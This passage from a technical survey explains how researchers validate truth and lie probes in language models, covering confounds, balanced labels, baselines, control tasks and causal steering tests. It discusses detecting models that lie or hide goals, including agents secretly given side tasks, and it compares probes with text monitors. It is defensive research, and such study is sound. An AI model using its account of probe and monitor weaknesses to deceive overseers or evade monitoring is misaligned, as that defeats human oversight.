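$$\mu_A - \mu_D = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]}_{\text{verdict}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]}_{\text{correctness}}$$

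Groups B and C show which part dominates, because a probe for correctness should rank B higher and a probe for the verdict should rank C higher. Lu trained mass-mean probes on correctness labels alone, from all four groups, and tested them on the other subject. In all eight tests the probes ranked C above B, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that order. When Lu used the two parts as separate probes, the verdict part predicted the verdict on the other subject with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness part predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441. The gap remained after Lu removed the effects of likelihood and answer length.

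This is less damaging than it sounds, because groups B and C contain only answers that the model confidently misjudges. To rank them correctly, a probe would need information that the model has but didn't use in its verdict. Following the verdict is close to the goal for a lie probe, which is supposed to go by what the model believes, but it is a serious fault in a probe meant to catch factual errors. Such a probe will tend to miss the errors the model is sure about, and Lu's selection doesn't show how often those occur in ordinary use.

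### Balancing the labels

Researchers can design training data so that the text gives fewer clues to the label, instead of testing afterwards whether a probe tracks something other than truth. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, about three quarters of which end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends only on whether the last reply is a falsehood.

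| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Lie |
| False | Yes | Lie |
| False | No | Honest |

With equal numbers of each kind, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label. Bhandari and colleagues get the same structure by appending "True" or "False" to each answer. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) applies the idea to probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is being tested. It reports that such probes easily reach nearly 100% by relying on the format of test questions, so the study trained others on data in which tests and ordinary requests appear in both formats.

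Balancing doesn't remove every shortcut. Suppose long first answers are usually false. The rule "lie if the answer is long and the reply is Yes, or short and the reply is No" then beats chance without knowing the facts. A linear probe given only length and the last word can't express this rule, but a neural network can. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters for their results because their best probes were usually small networks. On PopQA with Gemma, the network reached 0.65 and the best linear probe 0.56.

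Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced length and the number of messages, and mixed supplied text into the sets that the models had written themselves. Their most direct check on the text uses two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so the same denial is a lie only when that model gives it. A probe trained on their data separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The text can't explain this result, but some other difference between the two organisms could, since their training differed.

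### An open-ended list of rivals

Levinstein and Herrmann listed eleven properties that a probe could be detecting instead of truth, and later work keeps adding more. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on memorised knowledge, so probes have trouble detecting errors that arise from the same recall process as correct answers. A sceptic can therefore argue that, however many tests a probe passes, they rule out only the alternatives someone thought of.

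The "Did you lie?" probe's results support the sceptical view. On Gemma 4 it scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but only 0.171 when both answers were under the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders, and that one of them might make their own probe fail.

But the same result shows that a test can reveal when a probe is tracking a feature other than truth, even if nobody has named that feature. The shared-persona control did this because it changes many features at once, although it couldn't identify the one responsible. Researchers also don't have to test every combination of features, which would take 2,048 kinds of statement for eleven yes-or-no features. For a mass-mean probe, each feature only has to be equally common among true and false statements, as long as the features' effects on the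 activations are additive.

Some rivals on the list are also easier to test than the objection suggests. To separate truth from common belief, a researcher can use popular misconceptions that the model knows to be wrong. "Accepted by the scientific community" is harder to separate from truth, because researchers rely on scientific opinion to label the statements. A probe for that property would agree with a truth probe on every scientific claim in the test set and differ only where the experts are mistaken. The difference doesn't matter for catching a model that contradicts established facts, but it matters a great deal for the original hope behind CCS, which was to learn from a model things that people can't check.

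## Comparing the probe with prompting, logits and other simple methods

A probe that tracks truth adds little if a simpler method catches the same falsehoods. Asking a model whether a statement is true, for example, requires no training data or access to the activations. Researchers therefore run simpler methods, called baselines, on the same test data as the probe. Each baseline rules out a different explanation for a high probe score.

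| Baseline | What it means if the probe does better |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, or comparing its logits for "true" and "false" | The activations contain something that the model's answers leave out |
| A classifier that sees only the text | Wording alone doesn't explain the score |
| A probe with random weights | The direction matters, and an arbitrary one would do worse |
| A probe trained on random labels | Memorisation and lucky settings don't explain the score |
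| A second model that judges the transcript | The probe catches things that a reader of the text misses |

### Logits and calibrated few-shot prompting

After the last layer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that "TRUE" has a logit of 4.1 and "FALSE" one of 3.6. Both probabilities may be small, because the sum covers the whole vocabulary, but the sum cancels out when one compares the two:

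$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE}) = 4.1 - 3.6 = 0.5$$

If the answer has to be one of these two words, the probability of "TRUE" is $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 62%. The most likely reply is "TRUE" whether the difference is 0.5 or 5, so the logits give more information than the reply.

Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. The difference between two logits is therefore also a linear probe, with weights that come from the model's own training. A trained probe has new weights chosen using labels, often at a better layer, so it should usually outperform the logit difference somewhat even if the model's outputs aren't deceptive.

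Marks and Tegmark used a stronger version of this baseline, calibrated few-shot prompting:

1. Write a prompt with a few labelled statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan. This statement is: TRUE". End it with the statement to be tested and the words "This statement is:".
2. Subtract the probability of "FALSE" as the next token from that of "TRUE".
3. Do this for every statement in the test set.
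4. Put the dividing line where half of the statements count as true.

The last step corrects for a model that favours one answer. Suppose two true statements get differences of 0.50 and 0.35, and two false ones get 0.20 and 0.05. With a threshold of zero, all four count as true and accuracy is 50%. With the threshold at the median, 0.275, accuracy is 100%. In practice the gain was a few percentage points. The step also assumes that half of the statements are true, which a user wouldn't know. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't require a threshold.

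Marks and Tegmark tried different numbers of examples in the prompt, then tested several prompts with the chosen number and kept the best. They still called the result a "surprisingly weak baseline" and left it out of their main comparison. However, their probes were trained on far more examples than the prompts contained. One training set included more than 1,500 labelled number comparisons.

### Why probes and answers disagree

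In the original tests by Burns and colleagues, CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average. Gaps like this encouraged the idea that models contain knowledge that their answers don't reveal. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined where such gaps come from. (This is not the Liu group that trained probes on 41 datasets.) They trained linear probes on the last layer of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and compared the probes with the probabilities the models gave to each answer.

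| Questions | GPT2-XL, own answers | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, own answers | GPT-J, probe | GPT-J, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe did better in all six comparisons, but its lead doesn't show how often a model "knows" an answer that it doesn't give. A talk on the paper gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and a probe that is right 75% of the time. These totals don't establish that the model has hidden knowledge on 5% of the questions, because they would be the same if the probe corrected 20 answers in every hundred and got 15 wrong that the model had right.

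Liu and colleagues therefore sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

- In what they call confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They use the word for consistency with earlier papers and don't claim any intent.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

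Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probes made many errors there too. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The clearest difference was in calibration (whether predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time). The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while GPT-J's own answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

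The comparison was also unequal, as Liu and colleagues point out. The probe learned from a training set, while the model got one prompt with no examples. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Much of the probe's advantage thus seems to have come from the labels. But fine-tuning changes the whole model, so this result doesn't show how well the original model could have answered with a better prompt. Liu and colleagues think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK, where both models were close to guessing.

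They also combined the two methods in a weighted average, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples. The average beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe did not capture.

In the later study with 41 training datasets, probes still scored about six points higher than direct questioning on new tasks, but they had again been trained on labelled data.

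### Random weights and simpler methods

Farquhar and colleagues used a probe with random weights as a floor for their results and logistic regression trained with the correct labels as a ceiling.

An untrained probe can score well above 50%. Choosing which end of its direction counts as "true" by which choice scores higher adds a few points on a small test set. If truth is prominent in the activations, many arbitrary directions will also overlap with it. Untrained linear probes average about 75% on some easy datasets, so a method that reaches 80% on one of these improves on them by only about five points.

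Simple trained methods are a harder test for a new technique. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) pointed out that PCA and linear discriminant analysis reached 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS in the original results. These percentages overstate how close the simpler methods came, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Counting only accuracy above 50%, PCA still reached more than 90% of what CCS did.

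The reason is visible in the algebra. Let $X$ be the score that some direction gives the "Yes" version of a question, and $Y$ the score it gives the "No" version. Both average zero once each group's mean has been subtracted, so the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

PCA looks for the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles the confidence term in the CCS loss. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which resembles the consistency term. PCA on contrast pairs therefore rewards most of what the CCS loss was designed to reward, and Emmons concluded that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs. The small remaining gap may come from a constant that CCS can adjust and the other two methods can't. Emmons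 suggested comparing AUROCs to test this.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this in work on grammar. Their control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels mean nothing, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is then

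$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 95% accuracy on real parts of speech and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. A probe with 96% on real ones and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of 6 points, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model despite being slightly higher. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks on parts of speech and more selective.

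The test has to be adapted for truth probes. If every statement gets its own random label, the probe learns nothing that applies to new statements, and even a large probe will score about 50% on them. The random labels therefore have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as a country name. A researcher could label every sentence that ends in "Peru" as true and every sentence that ends in "Vietnam" as false, then test the probe on new cities. A high score would show that the probe can easily learn a rule about country names, so it might also have learned one from the real labels.

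*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies control tasks to a different question, whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. For a truth probe, shuffling labels within each topic or prompt template would work the same way.

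Low selectivity doesn't always discredit a probe. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. Activations often retain which word the model has just read, so a probe can easily learn random labels when each word always has the same one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task itself because it gives "love" the same label whether the word is a noun or a verb, which makes memorising a list the best strategy. Selectivity is more useful for comparing two probes on the same activations than for validating a single probe.

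### Classifiers that see only the text

The simplest text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, but on words instead of activations. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached only 54% accuracy on their simple statements. Lies that a model was instructed to tell are easier to detect from the text, and Goyal and colleagues' text-only classifiers had mean AUROCs of up to 0.914.

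A baseline classifier trained on the text of the same examples matters most when a probe's score looks perfect. Natarajan and colleagues trained an additional probe on part of each of their ten test sets to estimate the highest score a probe could reach, and nine of these probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers, but the text alone might have too. Without the text baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the probes' performance required access to the model.

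*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses a more precise control for models fine-tuned to lie. It runs the same transcripts through the original model and applies the detector to that model's activations too. If the detector separates lies from honest answers in both models, cues in the text are enough to tell them apart. If it does so only in the fine-tuned model, it responds to something the fine-tuning added.

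### Questions after a suspected lie

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when they asked "Did you just lie?", which seems an obvious baseline for a lie probe. They therefore used 48 follow-up questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Of these, 24 concern lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They reset the conversation between questions and trained a logistic regression on the answers.

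The detector can use either the yes-or-no replies or the difference in log probability between "yes" and "no". The table gives the AUROC of both versions on new kinds of lie.

| Kind of lie | Questions about lying: replies | Questions about lying: logits | Ambiguous questions: replies | Ambiguous questions: logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
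| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The logits usually help because a lie can shift the probabilities without changing the reply. The detector may be measuring the model's readiness to lie, which would make it a poor measure of belief but still a strong baseline. Its output had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with the probability that the model would lie in its next answers. It could also flag a lie when the prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet said anything false.

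Activations don't necessarily improve on this method. Cooney and colleagues asked similar follow-up questions and trained one classifier on the log probabilities and another on the activations. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81 with log probabilities and 0.76 with activations. The log-probability classifier has only 50 inputs, so it is probably less prone to overfitting.

Researchers can also change how they question the model. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) have a model assess the accuracy of its own response, in one version presenting the response as another model's. If a model tends to rate its own answers as accurate, that bias should be weaker when the answer is attributed to another model, so this version is a more demanding baseline for a probe than asking "Did you just lie?"

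### What a probe adds to a text monitor

A probe used for monitoring doesn't have to beat a text monitor, because an organisation can use both. Parrack and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing text monitors alone with text monitors combined with a deception probe. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack's team also confirmed serious faults in the probes, including false alarms on fiction. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the study as evidence that probes do at least as well as text monitors on some tasks, but describe the results of such comparisons as mixed overall. In another study they cite, tools that use activations did not help an automated auditing agent.

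An invented example shows why the combination matters. A probe and a judge each classify 1,000 responses, and each gets 900 right.

| | Both right | Only the judge right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Unrelated errors | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

In the first row, the probe always agrees with the judge, so it adds no information, though it could replace the judge to save money. In the second row, the two disagree about 180 responses. If a person reviews those and always decides correctly, the number of correct verdicts rises from 900 to 990. The two methods' accuracies are the same in both rows, so a paper should also report how often the methods make the same mistakes.

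### Probes against text monitors in 2026

Hollinsworth and colleagues published the strongest case for probes in October 2026. They gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told them to complete a hidden side task. One test used 700 runs across 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, and the other used 3,140 runs from BashArena. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

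The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The differences were larger at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false positives. There, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, did.

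The simplest baseline, called the self-report logit, needs no probe. It compares the log probabilities that the agent assigns to the admitting reply and the denying reply. The best probe also beat this baseline in both agent tests at a 1% false positive rate.

The self-report logit baseline did much better when models denied having a hidden goal, a setting where the text gives a monitor little evidence. Across eight model organisms, it had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe. This result supports having access to the model but not the use of a probe, since comparing two logits did just as well. When a hint led models to change an answer, both methods were close to perfect on most of the larger models, but the probe did better on three others, including the smallest.

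Cooney and colleagues provide the main contrary evidence. Their judge, which read written reasoning, beat the probes on lies that models had been trained to tell, though the way they selected responses helped the judge.

### Making the comparison fair

The results of both 2026 comparisons depend on details that a table of scores doesn't show. Three of these should be the same for every method, and a fourth, cost, should be stated.

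A paper should test the probe and the other methods on the same responses, and report how many labelled examples each method used. If the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the model was given none, a fine-tuned model or a few-shot prompt is a better comparison than a prompt without examples.

**Tuning.** Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the training prompts mattered far more to their probes than any other choice, both on Llama 3.3 70B, where it explained 71.0% of the variance, and on Gemma 2 9B. A judge's prompt may matter just as much, so comparing the best of many probes with a judge that has a single prompt is unfair. Cooney and colleagues searched over layers and classifiers for their probes but set the judge's threshold by rule of thumb, so the judge's lead on trained lies is more impressive. On BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues' question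 to the agent mentions a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false alarms. That wording suits the test but may not suit a deployment in which nobody knows what to look for.

**Access.** Hollinsworth and colleagues' text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. The agent's activations can draw on anything still in its context. If that includes the instructions for the side task, the probe has indirect access to text that would settle the question for any judge. The self-report logit has the same indirect access, so the probe's lead over it is better evidence for the probe than its lead over the monitors. Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight ones because the providers' systems blocked some requests.

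A probe takes less compute than a judge because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway, while a judge has to process the whole transcript with a second model, possibly after every action. Hollinsworth and colleagues put the difference at several orders of magnitude. Follow-up questions fall in between, with one short continuation for "Did you lie?" and 48 for the full set of unrelated questions. A probe that only matches a judge can therefore still be worth using, for example to screen every response and send the suspicious ones to the judge. But a self-report logit that does equally well takes about as little compute as a probe that needs the same follow-up question, and it requires no training.

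## Testing whether the model uses the direction the probe finds

A probe can beat every baseline and still detect information the model doesn't use when it answers. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of the input, with a test for each. The table applies them to truth.

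| Condition | Applied to truth | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about whether statements are true | A probe succeeds on new statements |
| Use | The model uses that information in its task | Reducing the information makes the model's output worse |
| Misrepresentation | An activation can be wrong about a particular statement | Correcting the activation makes the output better |

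Both interventions should leave the other information in the activation roughly as it was. Suppose a model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" after "The man with the children", and the preference disappears when a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular. If the edit also damaged the information about sentence structure, the result doesn't show that the model was using the noun's number. Harding suggests running probes for other properties before and after the edit to check for such damage.

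Harding includes misrepresentation as a condition because a representation should help explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but rejects this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The dispute matters little for most experiments on truth probes, because they test whether the model uses the direction the probe finds.

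In Levinstein and Herrmann's example of the unreliable uncle, the nephew's forecasts meet the information condition but not the use condition, because the uncle doesn't base his investments on them.

The example also shows why the direction of an effect matters. If someone persuades the uncle that a share will fall, the forecast changes to a rise and the uncle sells. His behaviour changes with the forecast, but if the forecast were his belief, we would expect him to buy. A causal test of a truth probe therefore has to check that the model's answers change in the right way, not just that they change.

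### Swapping, adding and erasing

Researchers usually begin by looking for the tokens and layers whose activations affect the model's output. One way is activation patching, which swaps activations between two prompts. Marks and Tegmark used this method and found an effect at the statement's last word and full stop.

The location can vary even within one model. In LLaMA-2-70B, the activations at the full stop mattered for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations at the end of the prompt already encoded the model's answer. When Marks and Tegmark converted those activations directly into next-token scores, words such as "true" and "TRUE" scored highest.

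A swap replaces the whole vector, so it can't show which direction within the vector changed the model's output. The Toronto and Chicago activations may encode different information about the city as well as different truth values. To test a probe's direction $\theta$, researchers add it to the activation of a false statement or subtract it from the activation of a true one. Marks and Tegmark scaled $\theta$ so that adding it to the average false activation gives the same probe output as the average true activation.

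Researchers can also erase the direction. If $d$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\mu$ is the average activation, the edited activation is

$$x' = x - \left[(x - \mu) \cdot d\right] d$$

which is the formula that *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses for directions that distinguish human languages. Every activation then has the same position along $d$, and everything at right angles to $d$ stays as it was.

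Erasing a probe's direction doesn't always remove the information about truth. In the invented example, truth lies along (1, 0) but logistic regression finds (1, −1). Erasing (1, −1) leaves a difference of (0.5, 0.5) between the means of the true and false statements, which a new probe could find. Erasing the mass-mean direction makes the means equal, and Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess.

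Even after the erasure, a nonlinear probe might still succeed, as Harding points out, and so might the rest of the model. If the model's answers don't change, it may also have a backup mechanism. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the direction than a changed answer is that it does.

### The normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark measured the effect of adding or subtracting a direction with prompts that contain two labelled statements about Spanish words, then the statement to be tested and the words "This statement is:". They intervened on the test statement's influential activations and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The normalized indirect effect (NIE) from false to true is

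$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$$

where $PD^{-}$ is the average probability difference for false statements, $PD^{+}$ is the average for true ones, and $PD^{-}_{*}$ is the average for false statements after the intervention.

Suppose the average is −0.7 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones, and 0.5 for false statements after the intervention. The NIE is (0.5 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.7) = 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, so the intervention moved the false statements 80% of the way. Even an NIE of 0.4 would raise the average only to −0.1, and "FALSE" would still be the more probable answer on average. The NIE also becomes unstable if the model barely distinguishes true from false statements before the intervention, because the denominator is then close to zero.

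The table gives the NIEs for logistic regression (LR) and mass-mean (MM) directions. All the test statements were Spanish translations, which none of the probes was trained on.

| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | LR | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | MM | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
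| Cities and negations | LR | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | MM | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | LR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | MM | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | LR | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | MM | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | LR | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
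| Likely and unlikely text | MM | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

On LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction trained on cities has an NIE of 0.13 for the false-to-true intervention, compared with 0.77 for the mass-mean direction, although the two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap between accuracy and effect is even wider for the probes trained on both kinds of number comparison. Of these, the logistic regression probe is over 95% accurate on the Spanish statements, but its direction has an NIE of 0.07. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of direction have much closer NIEs.

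Part of the difference may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark's scaling makes the mass-mean shift equal to the full difference between the two class means, $\Delta$. For any other probe, the shift has length

$$|\theta| = |\Delta| \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the probe's direction and $\Delta$. At 45 degrees, the shift is 71% as long as the mass-mean one, and at 80 degrees it is only 17% as long. If logistic regression finds a direction far from the difference in means, it also gets a much weaker push.

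The size of the shift may also help explain why adding "smaller than" statements to the training data lowered the mass-mean NIE from 0.71 to 0.26 on the smaller model, even though it made the probe more accurate. In that model, true and false statements separate in roughly opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, so much of the difference between the means cancels out and the shift is shorter. Marks and Tegmark found the drop surprising and did not explain it.

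### An awkward control

The mass-mean direction computed from likely and unlikely text is a problem for this experiment. The probe classifies some true/false datasets worse than chance, yet its direction had a false-to-true NIE of 0.70 on the smaller model and 0.68 on the larger one. On the larger model, that was higher than the NIE of three of the four mass-mean truth directions, although Marks and Tegmark call it a good baseline that is still weaker than the truth probes. Its true-to-false NIE was lower, at 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.27 on the larger one.

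They suggest that it works because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated on the Spanish statements. If so, a truth direction could also have a high NIE while mostly encoding likelihood, so the experiment can't fully separate the two. The best evidence that the truth directions don't mostly encode likelihood comes from the one trained on cities and their negations. Likelihood's influence should largely cancel out in that training set, but the direction had the highest NIEs on the smaller model.

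A stronger test would be to repeat the experiment on negated translations, where likely statements are usually false. A researcher could also ask the model whether each statement is false instead of whether it is true. A direction that only made the word "TRUE" more probable would then push the model towards the wrong answer.

### Steering towards truthful answers

Other researchers shift activations to improve a model's answers, which is called steering. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the best-known early example, Li, Patel and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The best probe on LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy on TruthfulQA. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes towards "true" at every token the model wrote. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions,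 this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that the activations affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence that the model has a general representation of truth, because the directions came from TruthfulQA itself and the gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. A model can score as truthful by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so they multiplied truthfulness by the share of informative answers. Pushing the activations harder along these directions made the answers more truthful but less helpful.

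The best direction for detecting truth may also not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the mass-mean direction, $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the mass-mean direction, and a small $\lambda$ tilts that direction to separate the classes better. The best $\lambda$ was larger for steering than for probing in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The concepts were truth and sentiment, and the models came from three companies.

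Intervening along a probe's direction can fail to change the model's answers even if the model uses information about truth. Before concluding that the model does not use this information, a researcher should try the mass-mean direction from the same data.

### Moving a premise

A belief should affect other beliefs as well as answers. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of related statements. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and has winter in December, and the conclusion is that its shortest days are in December.

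In one experiment, researchers shifted a premise's activations in LLaMA-2-13B towards "false" along a probe's direction, then applied the same probe to the conclusion. The probability the probe assigned to conclusions that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, while the probability it assigned to conclusions that contradicted the premise rose. If the model had only copied the shift from one token to the next, both would have fallen. Shifts along the logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than shifts of the same length along the mass-mean direction, so shift length can't be the only reason for logistic regression's weak results.

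However, this experiment measures the effect on the probe's output, not on the model's answers. For a logistic regression probe on LLaMA-2-7B, trained without premises, the average probability assigned to a supported conclusion rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when the premise came first. But replacing the premise with random letters, which shouldn't affect the output, moved it up or down by about as much as the real premise did. Training on examples with premises roughly halved this error. So a direction can be part of how the model draws conclusions and still be sensitive to meaningless text.

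### Why a model might encode truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose why a model trained only to predict text might use information about whether statements are true. False statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps the model predict that more will follow. In a collection of news articles, they found that two event mentions from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict, though such pairs were still rare.

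They built a small artificial language to test the idea. Each sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, like two countries with their capitals. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once a model has memorised the correct attributes, it can check the first one to predict whether the second will be correct. If there are many possible attributes, this saves up to

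$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when predicting the second attribute. The saving is a full bit when half of the sequences are correct, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even at 99%, a one-layer transformer learned to separate true from false sequences. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could detect truth only after about 7,500. Around then, the model also became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was false. In a simplified version of the model, the memorised attribute and the one in the text partly cancel when they match, leaving a shorter vector. A later rescaling step turns this difference in length into a difference in direction and makes the model more confident in its prediction after a true statement.

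Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on statements about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times more probable after two true statements than after two false ones. Adding three times the mass-mean direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false statements.

The artificial language is far simpler than real text, and the researchers say other mechanisms could also produce a truth direction. If their account is right, though, a model may use information about truth to continue a false text with more falsehoods. In their account, "truth" also means agreement with what the training data usually state, so a direction can pass a test of whether the model uses it and still encode common belief.

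### Controls for a causal claim

A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so researchers need to compare the probe's direction with random directions of the same length. Cho and colleagues did this with a direction for correct answers on Qwen2-7B. Switching from a strong push one way to an equally strong one the opposite way changed the result by 9.1 percentage points for the learned direction, −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one. The learned direction also had a larger effect in five other models.

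Random directions are an easy control to beat. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so shifting activations in a random direction barely moves them along the truth direction or any other particular one. A direction for a known alternative to truth, such as likelihood, is a much harder control to beat. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions would probably have beaten random ones easily, but several didn't beat the direction derived from likely text.

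The test inputs should also differ from the data that produced the direction. Marks and Tegmark used directions found on statements about cities and numbers to change answers about Spanish words. Cho and colleagues used separate questions for training and testing, but all of them came from TruthfulQA, so their result is weaker evidence about truth in general.

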